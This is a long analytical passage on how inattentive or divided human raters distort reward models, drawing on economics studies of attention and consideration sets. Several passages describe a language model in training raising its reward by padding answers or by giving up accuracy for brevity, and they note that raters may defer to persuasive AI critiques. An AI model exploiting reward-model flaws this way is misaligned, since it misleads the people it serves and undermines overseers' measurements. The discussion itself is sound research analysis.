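Raters who read everything can still produce cycles when their choices are pooled, if they want different things. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these win rates to show how pooling affects a reward model. The cycle sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, and a single score fits best by rating all three responses equally. That loses about 0.08 bits per comparison, about 24 times the loss on Arena. Much milder disagreement could therefore account for Xing's result.

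Dong and colleagues add that a more detailed reward model can make the problem more visible. A network that can't distinguish two responses must give them the same score, which hides any cycle that runs through both. As the network distinguishes more responses, it loses less information about them, but more cycles appear that it can't fit. In their experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

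Pooled votes can violate Bradley–Terry even when raters agree on what each response is worth and each rater is equally attentive in every comparison. Suppose three responses are worth 2, 1 and 0, and half the raters are careful (β = 3) and half careless (β = 0.3). Pooling their votes gives log odds of 1.17 for each gap of 1, but only 1.53 for the gap of 2, where Bradley–Terry would require 2.34. The cycle sum is therefore about 0.82 instead of 0.

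Arena also pools votes across prompts and answers, because each vote on a pair of models concerns a different prompt and two different answers. One model may be better at code and another at poetry, and the mix of prompts can vary from pair to pair, which can produce cycles. A reward model scores a response to a given prompt, so it need not have this problem, but it is usually fitted to comparisons pooled across raters.

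In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to look for a pattern in the misfit. They gave each kind of pair its own multiplier on the score gap. This is the attention formula without defaults. Relative to unrelated models, the multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their records against other models implied 60.3%.

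Bakshi and colleagues read this as evidence against Xing's explanation. If votes were uninformative where differences are hard to spot, votes between near-copies should split more evenly than the models' scores imply, but they split less evenly. Dropping ties can't fully explain this, because the multipliers stayed above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues kept the ties, at 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13. It may explain part of it by hiding inattentive voters, since 44% of votes between versions were ties, against 35% for unrelated models.

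I think the result counts more against one account of attention than against the formula. The votes show that the conversion from score gap to log odds varies between pairs, but they don't establish why. Two similar answers may be easier to compare because they line up point by point, in which case β would be higher for near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues prefer the explanation that voters' random errors about two similar models largely cancel out, which produces the same multiplier. They can't rule out differences between voters, or differences between prompts finer than the 20 topics they controlled for.

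A cleaner test would use three or more responses to one prompt, have raters compare every pair, and record who gave each answer. With three nearly even pairs, it would need about 190 votes per pair for a cycle sum of 0.5 to reach twice its standard error. Rater identities are needed to separate lasting disagreement from noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50–50 split could come from raters who are all torn, from two firmly opposed halves, or from people with no preference who had to pick something. Asking the same raters again shows how much of the split is lasting disagreement.

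What a developer should do about a cycle depends on its cause. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic component to the usual score and treats both as preference. That makes sense if people's preferences are actually cyclic. In Xing's example, however, the values are 2, 1 and 0, and the cycle arises because raters don't want to read the long answer. The method would treat that effect as part of their preferences.

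### Giving each comparison its own multiplier

Putting β into the model would solve the problem in Xing's example if the developer knew the multipliers. Dividing each log odds by its β gives the true gaps, 0.4/0.4 = 1, 0.4/0.2 = 2 and 2/2 = 1, and the cycle sum is zero again. But the developer can estimate only the product βΔ from the labels on a pair, so information about β has to come from somewhere else.

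Bakshi and colleagues grouped pairs by the family relations between the models being compared, which they recorded before looking at any votes. They then had three multipliers to estimate, relative to a value of 1 for unrelated pairs. Statistical models with a few such parameters predicted held-out votes better than flexible ones that inferred unusual pairs from the votes alone, although most of the improvement came from predicting ties. The flexible models gained almost nothing overall and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs absent from the data used to fit them. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the family-based multipliers to newer releases, the improvement in predicting win odds was too small to establish.

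Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, assign β to each label with the help of a language model. They used questions designed to trigger known biases, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and simulated raters who chose the wrong answer three times out of four. A judge model estimated the probability D that the recorded choice reflected a bias, and the label then received

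β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. On the larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β was 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. After training against the resulting reward model, a language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time. With a fixed β it did so less than 2% of the time, and before any of this training, 42.4%.

This effect is large, but β works differently here from the attention multiplier. In Xing's formula, β is set for each comparison and is the same whichever response the rater picks, whereas in Horter and colleagues' method it depends on the pick. For example, one question might have three labels for the wrong answer and one for the right answer. If all four labels have the same β, the best-fitting reward gap is ln 3 divided by β in favour of the wrong answer, so changing β changes the gap's size but not its direction.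 If the three labels for the wrong answer have β = 0.05 and the one for the right answer has β = 0.95, the gap becomes about 2.5 in favour of the right answer.

Horter and colleagues' comparison supports this. On the smaller dataset, a β based only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias gave 9.4% correct answers, no better than the 9.9% from a fixed β. Using the judge's view of the chosen answer raised the share correct to 54.6%. So the judge's opinion about which answer is biased is what reverses the majority.

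That opinion comes from outside the labels, as Xing's result shows it must. Horter and colleagues also used known correct answers to tune the method. On the larger dataset, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to point the wrong way. Where the judge was more than 85% accurate at spotting a type of bias, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where it was less than 55% accurate, correct answers rose by at most one point.

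The method is useful when a judge can recognise raters' mistakes. It is least useful for the comparisons that worry Xing most, where the flaw is hard for anyone to find. If the judge also misses the wrong dose in the fourth paragraph, the label keeps nearly its full weight in the reward model's training.

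## Features that raters overlook

The attention multiplier β scales every feature of a comparison by the same factor. But a rater who misses a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph has usually still noticed that the answer is friendly or long. To describe this, a model needs a separate measure of attention for each feature of a response.

### Attention times weight

Suppose that responses differ in measurable features such as accuracy and brevity. Let w be the weight that a rater would give a feature after noticing it fully, and let m, between 0 and 1, be the share of that weight that enters the choice. The log odds of choosing a over b then equal the perceived gap:

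the sum over all features k of m(k) × w(k) × (x(k, a) − x(k, b))

Here x(k, a) is the amount of feature k in response a. The value gap Δ is the same sum with every m equal to 1.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1, but raters pay full attention to brevity and only 20% attention to accuracy. Response a is one unit more accurate than response b and one unit longer. The value gap is 3 − 1 = 2, so a would win 88% of the time if raters paid full attention to both features. The perceived gap is (0.2 × 3) − 1 = −0.4, so a wins 40% of the time.

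Collecting votes on many different pairs does not reveal the weight of 3 or the attention level of 0.2. A developer can learn from the votes that a unit of accuracy adds 0.6 to the log odds and a unit of brevity adds 1. But the 0.6 could come from a weight of 3 at a fifth of full attention, a weight of 6 at a tenth, or a weight of 0.6 at full attention. Even if raters fully notice brevity, a is the better response when m for accuracy is below 0.6, and b is better when it is above.

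Bradley–Terry fits these votes exactly. If each response's score is 0.6 times its accuracy plus its brevity, the score differences equal the log odds in every pair. All cycle sums are therefore zero, and no consistency test detects a problem. The votes also fit the formula with β and η from the previous section. With β at 0.2 and a default of 0.8 against the longer response, the log odds are 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.4.

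If raters pay equally little attention to every feature, only the scale of the scores changes, but uneven attention changes how much of one feature offsets another. Raters who noticed everything would accept up to three units of extra length for a unit of accuracy, but in the reward model's scores a unit of accuracy offsets only 0.6 units of extra length. A language model in training can therefore raise its score by 0.4 by giving up a unit of accuracy to save a unit of length, which raters who noticed both changes would count as a loss of 2.

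### Attributes that survey respondents ignore

Economists meet this problem in choice experiments, where people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as train journeys with different fares and travel times. To estimate how much people would pay for an attribute, economists divide the weight on that attribute by the weight on cost. The estimate can be wrong if some people ignored the attribute or the cost, a behavior called attribute non-attendance.

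Researchers either ask respondents which attributes they ignored ("stated" non-attendance) or infer this from their choices, usually with a latent class model, which sorts respondents into hidden groups. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard version. The model estimates one weight for each attribute, and each group has either that weight or zero, so six attributes give 2⁶ = 64 possible groups. Researchers then treat the share of respondents in groups with a zero weight for fare, for example, as the share who ignored fare.

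Rates of attribute non-attendance are high. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, cite a review of 32 articles in which, on average, 47% of respondents attended to every attribute and 30% ignored the cost. They also re-estimated two surveys. Allowing for non-attendance lowered willingness to pay by 15–20% in a survey on restoring a Florida estuary, but raised it by 14–27% for most catch limits in a survey on charter fishing trips. Ignoring non-attendance can therefore make estimates too high or too low. Three-quarters of the 70 choice experiment articles that Hindsley and colleagues found in six leading journals from 2021 to 2025 never mention it.

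Hess and colleagues doubt that as many people ignore features as these models imply. If people's weights vary but the model allows only zero or one other weight, it may put people who care a little about the fare in the zero group. They tested this on 368 British rail and bus commuters, who made ten choices each. The standard model implied that 44% ignored the fare. When they estimated the zero group's weight instead of fixing it at zero, it came out at −0.85, which is small next to the other group's −11.7 but clearly different from zero. When they kept the zero group but let the other weights vary continuously from person to person, the estimated share ignoring the fare fell to zero. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, the same change cut that share from 39% to 16%.

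A richer model can thus distinguish a small weight from a zero, but it can't distinguish indifference to a feature from failure to notice it. Someone who doesn't care about the fare has w = 0, and someone who never looked at it has m = 0, but the product is zero in both cases, so they make the same choices. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* asked people why they had ignored attributes and found that some did so because the attribute did not affect their utility. Zero is the right weight for those people, but for someone who overlooked the fare, a zero weight implies, as Hess and colleagues point out, an infinite willingness to pay for everything else about the journey.

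Evidence on asking people which features they ignored is mixed. Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2012), in *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, found that doctors' statements were a useful sign of what they had ignored when choosing prescriptions, but that allowing for non-attendance hardly changed the estimates of willingness to pay. Scarpa (2012), in *Inferred and Stated Attribute Non-attendance in Food Choice Experiments*, compared ways of inferring non-attendance from choices of beef and chicken and found that none was clearly best, although latent class models fit the data better.

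Asking people which attributes they ignored and inferring it from their choices both work less well for raters than for survey respondents. A commuter taking a survey sees the fare in a labelled row and knows whether they used it. A rater can report ignoring the formatting, but not an error they never noticed. Inferring non-attendance requires many choices from the same person, so a developer would have to record who cast each vote. The analyst must also know each option's attributes, and there may be no record of which responses contain the errors that matter most.

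### Hidden and visible taxes

Attention and weight can be measured separately if the same feature appears in a hidden form and a visible form, and people care equally about both. *Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) uses American sales tax, which most shops leave off the price tag and add at the till. A dollar of tax costs a shopper as much as a dollar of price, so the weight w is the same for both. If shoppers fully notice the posted price, their response to it reveals w, and their response to the tax reveals m × w, where m is attention. Dividing the tax response by the price response gives m, which Chetty and colleagues call θ.

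Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) ran an experiment in a California supermarket where the sales tax was 7.375%. For three weeks in 2006, they added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 products (cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants). Sales of these products fell by 7.6% relative to other products in the same aisles and to the same products in two other stores.

Chetty and colleagues estimated from ordinary price changes that a 1% price rise cut sales in these categories by 1.59%, so a price rise as large as the tax would cut them by about 11.7%. The tags should have cut sales by the same amount if shoppers normally ignored the tax completely, and not at all if they normally took full account of it. Sales fell by 7.6%, which gives θ = 1 − 7.6/11.7 = 0.35, meaning that shoppers reacted to the tax about a third as strongly as to the price.

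Chetty and colleagues surveyed 91 customers at the store, and three-quarters knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point. The median customer also knew the tax status of seven of the eight products in the survey. People can evidently know a fact and leave it out of a decision. Similarly, a pharmacist hired as a rater might know the correct dose and still overlook a wrong one, so hiring experts would not by itself raise m to 1.

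Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that 750 new tags could have put people off the aisle, regardless of what was printed on them. If this accounted for 2 of the 7.6 percentage points, θ would be 0.52 instead of 0.35. They therefore also studied beer, which didn't require adding tags. American states charge an excise tax on beer, which is included in the posted price, and most also charge sales tax at the till. Using tax changes between 1970 and 2003, they found that a 1% price increase reduced consumption by about 0.84% when it came from the excise tax and by about 0.03% when it came from sales tax. After they adjusted for the other goods that sales tax covers, θ was 0.06.

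The two estimates are far apart, so there is no general level of attention to hidden taxes that an analyst could apply to both deodorant and beer, let alone to raters. An analyst can still apply the method to raters, along with its main assumption that people choose correctly when the tax is visible.

### Showing raters the flaw

A critique that points out a flaw is the equivalent of the tag for raters. A developer could take two responses that differ only by a unit of accuracy, show some randomly chosen raters the pair alone, and show the others the pair with a critique of the less accurate response. In the running example, the better response would win 65% of the time without the critique (log odds 0.6) and 95% with it (log odds 3). Dividing 0.6 by 3 gives the raters' attention to accuracy, 0.2. Pairs that differ only in brevity provide a check. The shorter response should win 73% of the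 time in both groups, and if it doesn't, the critiques have changed more than raters' attention to accuracy.

The calculation works only if raters who see a critique judge the flaw for themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation from an AI assistant might always defer to the assistant. The 95% would then measure their trust in the assistant instead of the weight they put on accuracy.

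*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how the form of help affects this. Raters judged whether single sentences from an AI system's answers were accurate, so their judgments could be compared with a correct answer. Across 1,918 sentences, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the raters did better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to unaided raters and the rest to the AI brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

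Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the 280 sentences. Showing its explanation, verdict and confidence led raters to rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that raters with this evidence judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly. As raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the help that steered them most towards an answer made them less accurate.

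Deference also varies from person to person. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked labels suggested by an AI system showed a weak tendency to save work by reporting too few errors. Those with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong labels. A developer could measure deference by including some critiques of flaws that don't exist. If these change votes almost as much as true critiques do, raters are following the critic.

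Pointing out a flaw may also make it count for more than it should. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz review evidence that paying attention to something can itself change how much it affects people, as with an embarrassing photograph that hurts mostly while one is looking at it. A critique might likewise lead a rater to judge a response mainly by one clumsy sentence. Suppose a critique raises the weight of accuracy from 3 to 4. The developer would then estimate the weight as 4 and attention as 0.6/4 = 0.15, and would see nothing wrong in the votes.

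The wording of a critique is also a poor guide to how serious the flaw is. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which an AI system inferred reviewers' ratings of research papers from their written critiques. It inferred a 6 from one critique whose author had given the paper a 3. The study leaves open how to write AI critiques that help people without anchoring them.

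The supermarket experiment was less exposed to this problem because Chetty and colleagues measured the weight on money from ordinary price changes, without using the tags. A developer could do something similar by placing the same error in the first line of some copies of a response and in the fourth paragraph of others. Nobody would point out the error in either place, just as nobody pointed out the taxes on beer. If raters always notice the error in the first line, and it matters equally in both places, dividing the fourth-paragraph penalty by the first-line penalty gives their attention to errors further down. If they sometimes miss it in the first line too, the estimated weight is too low and the estimated attention too high. An exaggerated critique makes the estimated weight too high, so using both designs could bracket the true weight.

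### When only some raters notice

So far, an attention of 0.2 has meant that every rater gives accuracy a fifth of its weight. It could also mean that a fifth of raters notice accuracy fully and the rest not at all. Which interpretation we use barely changes a's share of the votes in the running example, but it matters a great deal when the difference in accuracy is serious.

| Weight of accuracy | Every rater gives it a fifth of its weight | A fifth of raters notice it fully |
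|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 73% | 42% |
| 30 | 99% | 42% |

In the right-hand column, a's share stops rising once everyone who notices the difference votes for a, because making b's error more dangerous doesn't change the votes of people who missed it. These votes no longer fit Bradley–Terry exactly, but the misfit is hard to detect. With a weight of 3, and a third response as long as a and as inaccurate as b, the cycle sum has a magnitude of about 0.19. Each pair would need roughly 1,450 votes for that to reach twice its standard error.

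Siththaranjan and colleagues study such mixtures as cases of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although mentioning them would help the students who need them far more than it would bother the others.

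The reward model ranks responses by average win rate, as in a Borda count, so a vote counts the same whether the rater cares slightly or enormously. What each rater noticed is also hidden context. Suppose that a is an appealing response with a dangerous error, b is a sound response and c is a poor one. Raters who miss the error rank them a, b, c, and raters who notice it rank them b, c, a. If 20% notice, a wins 80% of its comparisons, b wins 60% and c wins 10%. The reward model ranks the dangerous response first as long as fewer than a third of raters notice the error.

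Siththaranjan and colleagues compare this ranking with the ranking by raters' average utility. They prove that the two rankings agree if raters' differences act as the same kind of independent noise on every response. Hidden errors violate this condition because only some responses contain them. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

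Average utility is a sensible target when raters have different preferences, as with the Pell Grants, but it is the wrong target when some raters notice things that others miss. If a fifth of raters notice an error, the average gives the error a fifth of its weight, so even a perfect estimate of the average would reproduce the perceived gap. The developer wants the judgement of the raters who noticed the error but can't identify them from the votes.

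Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the model's input did not include which criterion the raters had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get harmful answers from a language model. Using the low end of each response's range as its score reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

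The same caution could catch an error that a few raters noticed, since their votes would pull down the bottom of the range. But it would also penalise responses that merely divide people by taste, and it could not catch an error that every rater missed. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that developers need ternary preferences, which cover three responses at a time, when raters differ in ways nobody has recorded. Even if these rankings reveal two groups of raters, the developer still has to work out whether the groups differ in what they want or in what they saw.

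### Length, format and confident tone

Length, format and a confident tone are probably the features with m closest to 1. Xing groups them with fluency as features that raters can check easily, unlike properties that take deliberate effort to assess, and cites earlier work showing that reward models learn such surface patterns. It is harder to say how much of the extra reward a model gives longer responses is a mistake, because at least three things can produce it. Raters may want the extra detail, they may take length as a sign of quality, or the reward model may use length as a proxy for something it can't measure.

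A reward model can learn to favour long responses even from raters who dislike length. Suppose each extra unit of length in the training data comes with two extra units of accuracy, and the reward model can measure only length. With the weights and attention of the running example, each unit of length changes the log odds by 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the reward model scores longer responses higher. A language model can then increase its reward by 0.2 for each unit of padding it adds, even though the padding adds no accuracy and lowers the rater's utility by 1.

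Subtracting the whole effect of length from the scores would remove the 0.2 earned by padding, but also the credit for the accuracy that came with the extra length. The developer needs pairs in which length and accuracy vary separately, such as a response and a padded copy of it. The developer can make similar pairs for format by turning a paragraph into bullet points, and for tone by removing the hedges from a claim.

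Such pairs measure how strongly a surface feature affects votes, but not whether raters value the feature itself or use it as a clue to quality. Jain and colleagues' finding that quoted evidence helps people without steering them suggests a test. A developer could measure how much a confident tone increases votes for a response, with and without evidence about the response's claims. Rational inattention predicts that raters who use tone as a clue will rely on it less when checking is easier. If they simply like a confident tone, it should increase votes equally in both cases.

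## Uneven responses to changes in one option

Chetty and colleagues measured attention by comparing two ways of charging for the same product. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) compares price changes in different products. Most earlier studies of consideration sets needed either a survey of what people had considered or a variable that affects attention but not value. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl let price affect both attention and value, and use the pattern of sales to separate the two effects.

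### Matching effects

If people consider every option, and a dollar matters equally to them whichever option they buy, then a small increase in option k's price moves as many customers to option j as the same increase in j's price moves to k. In both cases, the customers who switch are those for whom j and k are the two best options and almost equally good. In multinomial logit, both effects equal the price sensitivity times j's share times k's share.

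Under this rule, only the price difference matters when someone must choose one of two options. Making one insurance plan $100 more expensive has the same effect as making the other $100 cheaper, and raising both prices by $100 has no effect.

Limited consideration breaks this symmetry when a price affects what people notice. Many customers renew their insurance without looking at other plans. A large increase in their own premium may prompt them to shop around, but they won't notice an equally large cut in a rival plan's premium.

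### Asleep or awake

In Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's first model, each customer has a default, such as last year's plan. "Asleep" customers keep the default, while "awake" customers compare all the plans. The probability that a customer is awake, μ, depends only on the default's price.

The working-paper version, Abaluck and Adams (2017), *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, derives the result for two plans. Call the default plan 0 and its rival plan 1, with prices x₀ and x₁. Let s₀* and s₁* be their shares among awake customers. The shares among all customers are

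s₀ = (1 − μ) + μs₀* and s₁ = μs₁*

The default's price affects the rival's share in two ways, by waking people up and by changing what awake people choose:

∂s₁/∂x₀ = (∂μ/∂x₀)s₁* + μ(∂s₁*/∂x₀)

The rival's price affects only the choices of people who are already awake:

∂s₀/∂x₁ = μ(∂s₀*/∂x₁)

Awake customers consider both plans, so symmetry holds among them and the last terms of the two equations are equal. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves (∂μ/∂x₀)s₁*. Since s₁* = s₁/μ, dividing by s₁ gives

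(1/s₁) × (∂s₁/∂x₀ − ∂s₀/∂x₁) = ∂ ln μ/∂x₀

An economist can observe everything on the left. The right-hand side is the proportional change in the probability of being awake.

With only two plans, the shares add up to 1, so the expression in brackets simplifies to the effect on s₁ of raising both prices by the same amount. Awake customers don't react to that, because the price difference stays the same. If both plans go up by $100 and the rival's share rises from 10% to 15%, the probability of being awake must have risen by half.

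The argument does not depend on prices. Making both options better by the same amount should not change the choice, so if it does, attention has changed. In Xing's formula, an equal improvement leaves the value gap Δ unchanged, so any change in the log odds must come from β or η.

### How many people are awake

If the share of customers awake rises by half, it could have gone from 20% to 30%, with half of them choosing the rival, or equally from 40% to 60%, with a quarter choosing it. To find the actual share, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone wakes up once the default becomes expensive enough. They then add up the changes in ln μ from the current price to that price.

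With two options, an economist could keep raising both prices until the rival's share stopped growing. If it levelled off at 50% with everyone paying attention, its original 10% share would mean that 20% of customers had been paying attention.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl say the assumption can be tested because the two cross-effects should match again at very high default prices. But a match shows only that attention has stopped changing. If a fifth of customers never open their insurer's letters, the rival's share could level off at 50% with only 80% of customers paying attention, and the true starting figure would be 16%.

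The alternative is to assume that μ follows a logistic curve as the default's price rises. Data at two default prices are then enough, but the curve approaches 100%, so choosing it makes the same assumption.

### A separate chance for each option

In the other model, people consider each option with a probability, φ, that depends on that option's price. As in Manzini and Mariotti's model, they consider each option independently of the others, but here they always consider one default option.

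Suppose a $10 rise in a's price adds 3 points to the default's share, while a $10 rise in the default's price adds only 2 points to a's share. The extra point comes from people who no longer notice a. To convert it into a change in attention, the economist also needs to know how many customers a takes from the default. If the default's share is 50% with a on the market and 60% without it, a takes 10 points, so the extra point means that the rise in a's price cut the probability of considering a by about 10%.

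An economist needs data to get the 60%, which may come from a market where a isn't sold or where its price is so high that nobody buys it. Assuming a formula for φ can reduce the variation required. As before, finding the level of attention takes a further assumption, such as that people are certain to notice an option at an extreme price.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also combine the models, so that people may be asleep, or awake but aware of only some options. With ten options, the combined model has 45 differences between cross-effects and only ten unknown attention responses. Because there are more differences than unknowns, an economist can check whether the asymmetries follow the pattern the model predicts.

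### Ten products from a bookshop

To test the second model, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl needed choices from known consideration sets. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and had them make 50 choices from random subsets of ten products sold at the university bookshop, at random prices. Students had to look at the products on the screen for at least ten seconds and then choose one. Each student received the product from one randomly drawn choice, plus the change from their $25.

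The researchers made products more likely to appear when their prices were higher. They then gave the model the prices of all ten products and the students' 7,450 choices, but not the subsets.

An ordinary logit model, which assumed that students considered every product, estimated the effect of a one-dollar price increase on a product's value at −0.05. The estimate was −0.17 when the researchers used the subsets that students actually considered. Expensive products sold well because students saw them more often, so the ordinary model underestimated how much students minded paying more. The consideration model's estimate was −0.20 when fitted by maximum likelihood and −0.16 when fitted to the asymmetries. Its estimate of the effect of price on attention was 0.13 to 0.14, close to the 0.15 that the researchers had set.

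The model's estimates of how often products appeared were less consistently accurate. Abaluck and Adams report that the five rarer products appeared 18–20% of the time, but the model estimated 11–14%. Its estimates for the common products were within about five percentage points.

The researchers generated the subsets with the same formula that the model uses for attention. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover attention from real choices when that formula is correct, but it doesn't show that people notice products this way.

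Abaluck and Adams also tried the model on 2,441 hotel searches for which Expedia had randomised the order of the results. The model allowed a hotel's position to affect value, attention or both. Almost all of the estimated effect was on attention, and the estimated chance of considering a hotel fell from 53% in first place to 22% in tenth. In versions with 20 hotels or an option to book nothing, position also affected value, but the effect was at least 75% smaller than in an ordinary logit model.

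### Staying with the same drug plan

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the combined model to Medicare Part D, the American programme through which older people buy prescription drug insurance. Their data covered 79,286 people in 2008 and 2009, who each had about 12 plans to choose from. Nearly 94% kept the previous year's plan.

People's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of other plans. If everyone had considered every plan, the two sensitivities would have been equal.

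A model that assumes full consideration can fit so little switching only with a switching cost of $1,224 per person. The combined model estimates that 15% of people were awake and that the cost of getting used to a new plan was $287. An earlier version, which used only the default model and a different sample, estimated that 11% were awake.

The two explanations predict opposite results for a "smart default" policy that would move people to the cheapest plan but let them switch back. With full consideration, everyone would switch back. The combined model predicts that 96% of those moved would stay.

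It also predicts an average gain of only $46 a person, because many people would save less than the estimated cost of adapting to the change. Moving only the 24% whose savings exceeded that cost would raise the average gain across everyone to $114. These figures come from simulations of an untried policy, and unlike in the bookshop experiment, there was no record of what people had considered.

### Asymmetry without inattention

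The method attributes every asymmetry to attention, which is justified only if price has the same marginal value in each option. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* gives a counterexample in which everyone considers every option, but an extra dollar is worth 1 + λ times as much to people who choose option 1. The effect of option 1's price on demand for option 2 is then 1 + λ times the effect of option 2's price on demand for option 1. With λ = 0.5, an economist would find the first effect 50% larger and wrongly conclude that attention had changed.

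Abaluck and Adams discuss other possible causes of asymmetry. People who react to percentage changes may respond less to $10 on an expensive plan than on a cheap one, although the effects still match when both plans start at the same price. Loss aversion preserves the symmetry if it is equally strong for every option.

Matching effects don't prove full attention either. If half of all customers are asleep regardless of prices, the two cross-effects are equal. The effects also match in the 70–30 example if the inattentive raters flip a coin equally often before and after the change. Overlooking a feature to the same degree in every option also preserves symmetry, so a developer could find perfectly matching effects among raters who read both responses but routinely miss wrong doses.

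### Finding a default in a pair

The default model works with two options, so it can be applied to forced choices, but it is hard to know which response an inattentive rater would choose. In Medicare, the default was last year's plan. For raters, the natural candidate is the answer shown first, since someone who finds it acceptable may not consider the other.

Human preference data don't show that raters favour the first answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that the later answer may leave a stronger impression, or that better models may have supplied more of the second responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a larger dataset, also shows little position bias. AI judges do favour the first answer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test that showed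 judges each pair of answers in both orders, they chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%.

The average bias can be small even when many raters are inattentive. If half of the raters always click on the left and the other half always click on the right, the biases cancel, and the developer no longer knows which side any given rater defaults to.

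The model with a separate probability for each option is harder to use. Removing one response from a pair leaves the rater no choice, so removal can't show how the two compete. This isn't a problem if raters always consider one particular response, because the other's share is the probability that raters consider it times its share among those who do. The equal-improvement test then works as before, although it doesn't show which response's improvement changed attention.

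If raters might overlook either response, the test can fail to detect a change. Suppose two responses are equally good and raters consider each one 60% of the time. Improving both might raise this to 80%, but the split would stay at 50–50 by symmetry.

### What could stand in for price

To improve two responses equally, a developer needs a change that can be made to either one and that raters value equally in both. Adding length doesn't meet this requirement, because an extra paragraph may complete a short answer but spoil a long one, and it also changes how much there is to read. Raters also disagree about the value of length. People in the *PRIMEAPE* data chose the longer response 60.2% of the time overall, but especially often in Hindi. Correcting an error isn't much better, because fixing a typo may matter more in an otherwise polished answer.

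Money comes closest to what an attention test needs. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected over 25,000 judgements of how much raters would pay to replace one response with a better one. They assume that a dollar is worth the same whichever response the rater gets, which is reasonable for small sums. But the raters paid nothing, and a rater who overlooks a wrong dose in a response will also name too low a price for correcting it. An attention test requires real money attached to the responses.

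Raters must also care about the answer, or they will take the larger payment. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people what they would pay for a weekly subscription to AI assistants they had just used, under rules that made an honest bid the best one. The principle that choices should have consequences for the person making them can also apply to single responses.

### An experiment with bonuses

A developer could recruit people who need to complete the same tax form and offer them two responses, a and b, that explain how. Each person receives $5 and can use only the response they choose. The screen opens with one response, picked at random, already selected and the other behind a button. Choosing a response also brings a small bonus or charge. The developer draws these amounts at random, separately for each response, and tells participants that the amounts are unrelated to quality.

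People see the hidden response's bonus only when they open that response. As the default model requires, their decision to look can therefore depend on the selected response's bonus but not on the hidden one's. The analysis uses people who happened to get the same bonus on both responses. Equal bonuses cancel however people perceive them, so the analysis also works if some people think in percentages.

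The results for people who started with a selected might look like this.

| Bonus on both responses | People who compare the responses | People who choose b |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 40% | 28% |
| 10 cents | 60% | 42% |
| $2 charge | 100% | 70% |

The developer doesn't see the middle column and has to infer it. When the bonus falls from 50 to 10 cents, b's share rises by half, so attention must have risen by half. If the $2 charge gets everyone to compare the responses, b's 70% share in that row is its share among attentive people, which implies a value gap of 0.85 in b's favour. Dividing 42% by 70% then shows that 60% of people compared the responses at 10 cents. With only the first two rows, the developer would have seen majorities for a, the worse response.

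People who started with b selected provide a check on the last row. If everyone compares the responses, 30% of these people should choose a, and the shares of the two hidden responses should add up to 100%. If the shares were 63% and 27%, about a tenth of people would still be accepting whatever was already selected.

The software can also record who pressed the button, which provides another check. If many more people opened the second response than the choices imply, some probably opened it without reading it properly.

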